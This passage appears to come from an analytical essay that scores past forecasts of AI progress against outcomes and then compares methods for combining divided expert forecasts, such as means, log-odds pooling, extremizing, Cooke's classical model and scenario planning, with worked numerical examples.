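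Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, had given the Millennium question a 7% chance by the end of 2027. One reason was that Todd expected AI to be better at solving hard problems with known answers than at having new insights. Some gap remains. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) puts AI's success rate on well-defined research problems at 90%, but by autumn 2026 AI had solved only five of the 49 open problems in a separate FrontierMath collection on its own and helped people solve another five.

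### Time horizons, code and revenue

The median LEAP expert forecast that METR's 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. That also looks too low, since a model had nearly reached it by May. When the survey opened on 20 April, the Forecasting Research Institute gave panelists a baseline of 1.5 hours. Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year takes 1.2 doublings in 8.4 months, or one every seven months, which matches METR's old long-run trend. At the faster rates METR published in January 2026, with doubling times of 131 and 89 days, the horizon would reach about 6 and 11 hours respectively by the end of the year.

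Todd, who forecast 6 hours, made a related mistake on other questions. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd often chose a number halfway between that trend and the slower one before it. Todd also overlooked that on a logistic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Todd forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive-programming problems, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, three quarters of superforecasters predicted a score of 60% or lower on the benchmark's hard problems for 2030.

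Revenue forecasts were too low again. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the total was $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the frontier companies may turn out too high. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd judges that they were right.

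### AI 2027 and the company leaders

AI 2027 is the best-known forecast that erred in the other direction. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 by estimating how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario. For example, the scenario predicted that OpenAI's valuation would rise from $300 billion to $500 billion in about two months. It took about six, roughly a third of the predicted pace.

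Overall progress was estimated at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and a preliminary update in July raised the estimate to 75%. The scenario clearly missed on software benchmarks, predicting a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. The time horizon was on pace with a typical run of the model behind AI 2027, but well behind the curve in the published chart, which contained an error.

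In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. This transition would last from late 2027 to mid-2029 at 65% of the predicted pace, or from about August 2027 to the end of 2028 at 75%.

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging them individually instead of by category had already given 75% in February. The authors also graded their own predictions, though they had little to gain from finding that their scenario's pace was too fast. The scenario was never their median forecast, so slower progress doesn't by itself show that their probabilities were wrong.

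Company leaders were the only group in Todd's comparison to be mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. Someone who expected whatever they promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done fairly well. One claim that can be checked against this rule is from January 2025, when Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were a year to a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes. A solution came after 20 months, but from OpenAI. By contrast, the Clay Mathematics Institute's president said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of the Millennium problems.

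Other claims look less accurate. Murphy and colleagues found that leaders of the top laboratories had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The 2026 prediction looks wrong, because the year is nearly over and OpenAI's agents have been completing, without help, fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in the company's own research. It is too soon to judge the others. Leaders also rarely attach probabilities to their claims, so it is hard to score them alongside a panel's forecasts.

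### Did disagreement warn of the errors?

If disagreement were a reliable warning of error, experts would have disagreed most on the questions they got most wrong. LEAP's published spreads allow a rough check. In the table, errors are in percentage points, and the Millennium outcome counts as 100%. The errors for FrontierMath in 2027 and 2030 are minimums, because the best score on record can't fall.

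| Question | Median forecast | Middle half of experts' medians | Error | Shared part of squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 2025 | 31% | 27%–38% | 10 | 62% |
| FrontierMath, 2027 | 55% | 41%–70% | At least 39 | At least 77% |
| FrontierMath, 2030 | 75% | 60%–90% | At least 19 | At least 42% |
| Millennium problem, 2027 | 10% | 3%–20% | 90 | 98% |
| Millennium problem, 2030 | 20% | 10%–50% | 80 | 88% |
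| Millennium problem, 2040 | 60% | 30%–81% | 40 | 53% |

The last column is based on the rule that the experts' average squared error equals the squared error of their mean forecast plus the variance of their forecasts. The calculation treats each median as a mean and estimates the standard deviation by dividing the interquartile range by 1.35, which assumes a normal distribution. For FrontierMath in 2027, this gives a variance of about 450, compared with a squared error of at least 1,521 for the median forecast. The percentages for the Millennium forecasts are especially rough because those forecasts are skewed.

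Every outcome was above the middle half of the forecasts. In most rows, the experts shared most of the error, so consulting a different panelist would usually have produced a similar miss. On FrontierMath, disagreement gave some warning of error, since both the spread and the error were larger for 2027 than for 2025. On the Millennium question, disagreement was misleading, because the experts were closest together on 2027, where their error was largest, and furthest apart on 2040, where it was smallest.

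That pattern is partly arithmetic, because when nearly everyone gives an event a low probability, their answers can't be many percentage points apart, and all of them will be badly wrong if it happens. We can't tell from the four questions in the 2022 tournament whether disagreement predicts error, because the result depends on how disagreement is measured. In percentage points, experts and superforecasters were closest together on the Olympiad, which both groups got most wrong, and furthest apart on QuALITY, which they got least wrong. But the ratio between their forecasts was largest on the Olympiad (3.7 to 1) and smallest on QuALITY (2.2 to 1).

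The experts' ranges were a slightly better guide on FrontierMath. For 2025, the typical 50% range was 23% to 41%, and the outcome fell just inside it. The upper ends of the ranges for 2027 and 2030 were 70% and 93%, and AI has already scored above both.

### Reasons to discount the record

These outcomes provide less evidence than their number suggests. FrontierMath at three dates is a single series, and the Olympiad and Millennium results probably owe much to the same development, reasoning models. If *n* outcomes have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they reveal as much about a group's average bias as

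*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent outcomes would. Ten outcomes with a correlation of 0.5 count as fewer than two. A group that was wrong about reasoning models would look bad on all of these questions, even if it had judged everything else well.

Early scores also favor people who forecast fast progress, because a question about whether something will happen by the end of 2030 can resolve as "yes" at any time but as "no" only when 2030 ends. Suppose forecasters consider 20 milestones, of which ten will happen by then, two in each year from 2026. At the end of 2027, four questions have resolved as "yes" and none as "no". Someone who gave every milestone a 90% chance has a Brier score of 0.01 so far, where lower is better, and someone who gave each 50% has 0.25. Once all 20 have resolved, the first forecaster's score will be 0.41 and the second's will still be 0.25.

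The Millennium results and the later FrontierMath forecasts can be checked now only because AI moved so quickly, which biases them toward showing underestimates. Forecasts for a fixed date that has passed don't have this bias. Among these, the 2022 tournament's forecasts were still large underestimates, but LEAP's experts were only 10 points too low on FrontierMath for 2025, and AI Digest's respondents were close on most benchmarks.

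Most of the resolved questions also concern test scores, and accuracy on these is weak evidence of how well the same people can forecast AI's effects. AI Digest's respondents did worse on revenue and public concern than on benchmarks, underestimating revenue and overestimating public concern. Raising every forecast to allow for past underestimates would have improved the forecasts for revenue and most of the mathematics questions, but worsened those for SWE-bench Verified and public concern.

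## Combining forecasts that differ and reporting the result

Past forecasts of AI have erred in both directions, so no standard correction will turn a divided panel's answers into one reliable number. If five experts put the chance of an event by 2030 at 2%, 10%, 30%, 70% and 95%, an analyst has to choose a rule for combining those estimates. The right rule depends on what the experts know and how much of that knowledge they share.

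### Three averages

The mean of the five probabilities is 41%, and the median is 30%. Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so the five forecasts become about 0.02, 0.11, 0.43, 2.33 and 19. Their product is 0.043, and its fifth root is 0.53. Converting back to a probability gives 0.53/1.53, or 35%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer.

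The choice of rule matters when it would change a decision. If a precaution is worth taking when the chance of the event is above 38%, an agency that uses the mean will take it, but one that uses either of the other rules won't. If the threshold is 20%, all three rules favor the precaution. An analyst can therefore calculate all three results first and argue about the rule only if they fall on different sides of the threshold.

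*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online post, argues that the mean suits a panel in which one expert has the right model and nobody can tell which. If each expert is equally likely to be that one, the chance of the event is the average of their forecasts. The mean also ensures that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 100%. Suppose a survey asks whether AGI will arrive before 2035, between 2035 and 2050, or later, if ever, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. The mean gives each outcome a third. The geometric mean of odds gives each about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. An analyst can rescale these numbers to total 100%, but then the forecast for one outcome depends on whether the survey also asked about the others.

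The geometric mean is more sensitive than the ordinary mean to extreme forecasts, which is useful if those forecasts reflect strong evidence. If the first expert learns of a serious obstacle and moves from 2% to 0.01%, the ordinary mean barely changes, while the geometric mean falls from 35% to about 16%. But a careless answer of 0.01% would lower it just as much, and a single forecast of exactly 0% makes the combined forecast 0%. Adamczewski couldn't use this rule on the ESPAI responses because so many respondents' curves were practically at 0 or 1. When he raised every probability below 10% to 10% and lowered every probability above 90% to 90%, the geometric mean came out close to the ordinary mean.

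A commenter on the post simulated experts who all watch the same evidence but stop at different times. Averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities, because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from experts who had watched for longer. The commenter added that medians and averaged log odds had consistently beaten the mean on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. That is useful evidence for forecasts of next year's events, but the argument for the mean is stronger for AGI, where experts often hold rival models and nobody knows which is right.

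### Shared and separate evidence

All three averages lie between the panel's lowest and highest forecasts, but the best answer can lie outside that range. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) describes a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed one. Somebody draws a coin, and two forecasters each see it land heads. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so each forecaster gives a 2/3 chance that the coin is two-headed. If both saw the same flip, the combined forecast should also be 2/3. If they saw separate flips, the odds double twice, from 1:1 to 4:1, and the combined forecast should be 4/5. The forecasters report the same numbers in both cases, so no formula that uses only those numbers can give the right answer in both.

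Analysts who think experts hold separate evidence often extremize, or push the pooled forecast away from 50%. One method raises the pooled odds to a power *d* above 1. With *d* = 2, the five experts' pooled odds of 0.53 become 0.28, a probability of 22%. A power equal to the number of experts is right if their evidence is entirely separate and they all started from 50%.

| Rule | Result | Panel that it suits |
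|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 41% | One expert has the right model, but nobody knows which |
| Median | 30% | Some of the extreme answers are careless |
| Geometric mean of odds | 35% | The evidence is mostly shared, and extreme answers come from those who have more of it |
| Geometric mean, *d* = 2 | 22% | The evidence is partly separate, and everyone started from 50% |
| Geometric mean, *d* = 5 | 4% | The evidence is entirely separate, and everyone started from 50% |

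Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, developed a rule for combining forecasts with one adjustable parameter and tested it on forecasts from more than 1,300 experts. The right amount of extremizing, which means moving the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%, varies with the panel. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) notes that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or none.

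The starting point matters as much as the power. If two experts with separate evidence both arrive at 25%, the combined forecast should be 10% if they started from 50%, but 50% if they started from 10%. In general, if ℓ₀ is the log odds of the starting probability and ℓ̄ is the average of the experts' log odds, the extremized forecast is

ℓ = ℓ₀ + *d*(ℓ̄ − ℓ₀).

With *d* = 2 and a starting point of 10%, the five experts' combined forecast is 72% instead of 22%. Few AI forecasters share a starting point, so an analyst could raise or lower the same panel's combined forecast by choosing a different one.

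Extremizing also magnifies any error that the experts share. LEAP's 10% forecast for a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 was already far too low, and squaring the odds would have lowered it to 1.2%. AI forecasters share much of their evidence, so the power should usually stay close to 1.

### Weights from past accuracy

These rules treat all experts alike. The classical model, developed by Roger Cooke, instead gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. As Colson and Cooke (2017) explain in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, experts answer the questions of interest and also a set of test questions from their own field, often about ten. The experts don't know the true answers to the test questions, but the analyst does or will. In one study of foodborne illness, for example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef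 had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

Experts give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each question and receive two scores. Statistical accuracy is the probability that, if the expert's stated probabilities were right, the results would differ from them at least as much as they did. For example, a calibrated expert who gives ten independent 90% ranges has about a 7% chance of missing three or more answers, but only about a 1 in 110,000 chance of missing seven or more. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and can give zero weight to experts whose statistical accuracy is below a chosen minimum.

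Suppose one expert scores 0.5 for accuracy and 1 for information, and another scores 0.07 and 2. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.5 and 0.14, so the first expert gets 78% of the weight and the second gets 22%, although the second was twice as informative. Differences in accuracy are usually far larger. Across 33 studies, the best expert's accuracy score was typically about 890,000 times the worst's.

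Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested the method on 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. They set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 studies. The performance-weighted forecasts were considerably more informative but slightly less statistically accurate, with an average accuracy score of 0.43 against 0.54.

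Cooke and colleagues also randomly shuffled the answers among the experts in each panel. The real experts differed in skill far more than the shuffled ones, so chance can't explain their differences. D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan found much smaller differences in skill among most economic forecasters, so the value of performance weights may vary by field. Cooke invented the method, and some earlier tests by other researchers were less favorable. In the first of these tests, performance weights did better in only nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke argue that removing one question at a time biased this test against performance weights.

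*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to panels of language models. The weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though not the best result on every measure. They helped most when some models in a panel were unreliable.

For AGI, the difficulty is finding suitable test questions. An analyst could use next year's benchmark scores or company revenues, but Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short-term, precise questions doesn't guarantee good calibration on long-term, vague ones. People with early and late dates for HLMI were about equally accurate on Epoch AI's 2025 questions, so weights based on that accuracy would hardly have moved the pooled date. Hanea and Nane write in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that the method is also fairly demanding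 to carry out. It is better suited to forecasts a few years ahead, or to screening out people whose ranges are much too narrow.

### Pooling whole distributions

A forecaster can combine experts' date forecasts by averaging the ends of their ranges or by averaging the probabilities they give each date, which is called the linear pool. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2030, and another is 90% sure that it will arrive between 2050 and 2052. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 2039 to 2041, which both experts consider very unlikely. Cooke and colleagues call this way of combining distributions "a very common and rather severe mistake". The linear pool puts most of the probability on the two original ranges.

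Pooling the experts' distributions can also give a better central forecast than averaging their medians. In Cooke and colleagues' data, the error of the averaged medians was typically 1.46 times that of the median of an equally weighted linear pool, and 1.65 times that of the median of a performance-weighted one. On the salmonella question, the average of the medians was 533, while the medians of both pools were close to the true answer of 200.

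But the linear pool's ranges can be too wide. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) showed that a weighted average of different calibrated probabilities is never calibrated. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) extended the result to full distributions and proved that averaging calibrated forecasts spreads the probability too widely. When experts know different things, some of their errors cancel, so the average is more accurate than a typical expert. The pool's range should therefore shrink, but it grows because the pool adds the experts' disagreement to their own uncertainty.

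*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives an example with three equally good forecasters. Each has an average variance of 3.5, equal to its expected squared error. Pooling adds about 0.7 for disagreement, raising the variance to about 4.2, but the expected squared error of the average forecast is only about 2.8. The pool's standard deviation is therefore about 21% too large.

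An analyst who has enough past forecasts with known outcomes can correct for this. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, describes a method that passes the pooled probabilities through an adjustable curve. In its simplest extremizing form, the curve raises probabilities that are already above 50% and lowers those that are below it. The analyst chooses the shape of the curve that would have worked best on past questions.

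All this assumes that the experts are calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan point out that real forecasts are frequently overconfident, so the linear pool's extra width often helps. Shared error can still leave the range too narrow. Suppose a factor that none of the three forecasters in the example allowed for adds 10 to the outcome's variance. The expected squared error rises from 2.8 to 12.8, but the pool's variance stays at 4.2, so its ranges would have to be about 75% wider to match that error. For AGI there are no past outcomes to show whether the pool is too wide or too narrow, and LEAP's large shared errors on mathematics are a good reason not to narrow it.

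### How much pooling changed the ESPAI dates

Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 ESPAI shows how these choices affect a real forecast. The published method took the mean of respondents' probabilities for each year, separately for HLMI and FAOL. Adamczewski took the median and combined the two questions with equal weight.

| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
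| Published, HLMI only | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Adamczewski, HLMI and FAOL merged | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Merging the two questions caused almost all of the 26-year shift to a later 50% date. When Adamczewski applied his method to each question separately, the median years were very similar to the published ones. The headline date therefore depends much more on which question analysts count than on whether they use the mean or the median.

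The 80% date moved earlier, to 2103, because the median isn't affected by how extreme the latest forecasts are. Averaging the HLMI curve with the published FAOL curve would have pushed the date past 2110, since the FAOL curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Both changes can make the 20% date later, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

Adamczewski is moderately confident that merging the questions is an improvement but has very low confidence that using the median is one. He chose the median mainly because it gives the same curve whether he combines the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability. The narrower spread of dates (55 years between the 20% and 80% points instead of 79) is therefore not evidence that researchers were more certain than originally reported.

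### Combining a trend, a model and a theory

Gneiting and Ranjan note that, ideally, one would combine the information behind the forecasts and make a single forecast from all of it. A panel can rarely do this, because some experts can't fully explain their intuitions and others work for companies that keep their data secret. But an analyst weighing a trend, a model and a theoretical argument can usually list the information behind each one.

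Suppose an analyst is forecasting whether AI will automate AI research by 2032. Assuming at first that present methods can eventually do it, the analyst starts from a 20% chance, or odds of 1:4. The analyst judges the trend in time horizons to be three times as likely if automation will arrive by 2032 as if it won't, which raises the odds to 3:4, or 43%.

On its own, a model of AI research would multiply the starting odds of 1:4 by six. A factor of three comes from the time-horizon trend, which the model already includes, and a factor of two comes from its other inputs, such as measurements of how much AI speeds up researchers. The combined odds are therefore 6:4, a probability of 60%. Multiplying by both three and six would count the trend twice and give 18:4, or 82%.

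The theoretical argument belongs in a separate step, because it challenges the assumption that the trend and the model share. If the analyst sees a 30% chance that a fundamental obstacle blocks present methods, and a 10% chance that AI research will be automated by 2032 even so, the overall forecast is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%.

The 30% should already reflect any evidence against the obstacle, including recent progress. Lowering it again because the trend is strong would also be double counting.

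When it isn't clear whether two forecasts share inputs, the analyst can change one input and see which forecasts move. If changing the doubling time from 3.6 months to seven months shifts both the trend forecast and the model's date, the two forecasts are not independent.

### When to keep forecasts apart

A single forecast can hide a split among experts that readers need to know about. If half a panel expects automated research in about 2030 and the other half in about 2070, it is better to report two scenarios, with the reasons for each, and test plans against both.

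Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed this idea into robust decision making. An analyst tests each plan against many possible futures, looks for plans that do reasonably well in nearly all of them, and identifies the conditions under which the favored plan would fail. The analyst can compare plans by regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future. The table shows invented losses for a government preparing for automated research.

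| Plan | Loss if it arrives in 2030 | Loss if it arrives in 2070 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Start a full program now | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Start small and expand on a warning | 45 | 8 | 15 |

Starting small is not the best plan in either future, but it is close to the best in both. It also depends on recognizing the warning in time. Sarma and colleagues recommend setting concrete triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. If METR's 27-hour time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, around May 2027. An agency that reviews its plans once a year could easily respond late.

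Sarma and colleagues don't think triggers should set off automatic responses. AI systems have already passed professional exams and outgrown benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. People disagree about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. Sarma and colleagues also suggest basing different policies on different evidence. Security measures should take effect when a dangerous capability is demonstrated, while help for displaced workers can wait until effects on jobs are visible, provided governments have built the programs in advance.

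A decision still requires weights. If *p* is the chance of the 2030 scenario, the expected loss is 100*p* from waiting, 30 from a full program and 8 + 37*p* from starting small. Starting small is best only when *p* is between about 13% and 59%. The three averages of the five experts' forecasts, 30%, 35% and 41%, all fall within that range, but four of the five experts would prefer another plan based on their own forecasts.

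People who refuse to assign probabilities still have to decide which scenarios to include. Suppose a critic adds a scenario in which automated research arrives in 2027, before the small program can expand, with losses of 100 from waiting, 40 from a full program and 90 from starting small. The largest regret from starting small rises from 15 to 50, so the full program now looks best, even if the new scenario has only a one-in-a-million chance. Excluding the scenario requires judging that it is too unlikely to matter. Sarma and colleagues similarly note that precaution, taken to extremes, can justify almost any spending to avoid a possible catastrophe.

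### Reporting the forecast

A good report names the event precisely, gives the date of the forecast and explains how the analyst combined the answers. If another reasonable way of combining them would put the result on the other side of a decision threshold, the report should give both results. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasts to show how the probabilities would change under different policies, since an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance can't tell whether a particular action would make it less likely.

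Adamczewski recommends against reducing a survey to the single year by which experts see a 50% chance. Readers tend to remember one number and may choose whichever suits them. When he looked at 20 papers that cited the 2023 ESPAI, seven reported a result for HLMI or FAOL, and six of those reported only the earlier one, HLMI. He suggests giving two points on the distribution and the range that covers the middle half of the experts. A statement based on his analysis could read:

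In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast is a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Researchers disagreed widely, with the middle half giving probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. The forecast uses the median response and gives equal weight to the questions about tasks and occupations, which produced very different dates. It does not account for errors that the researchers may share.
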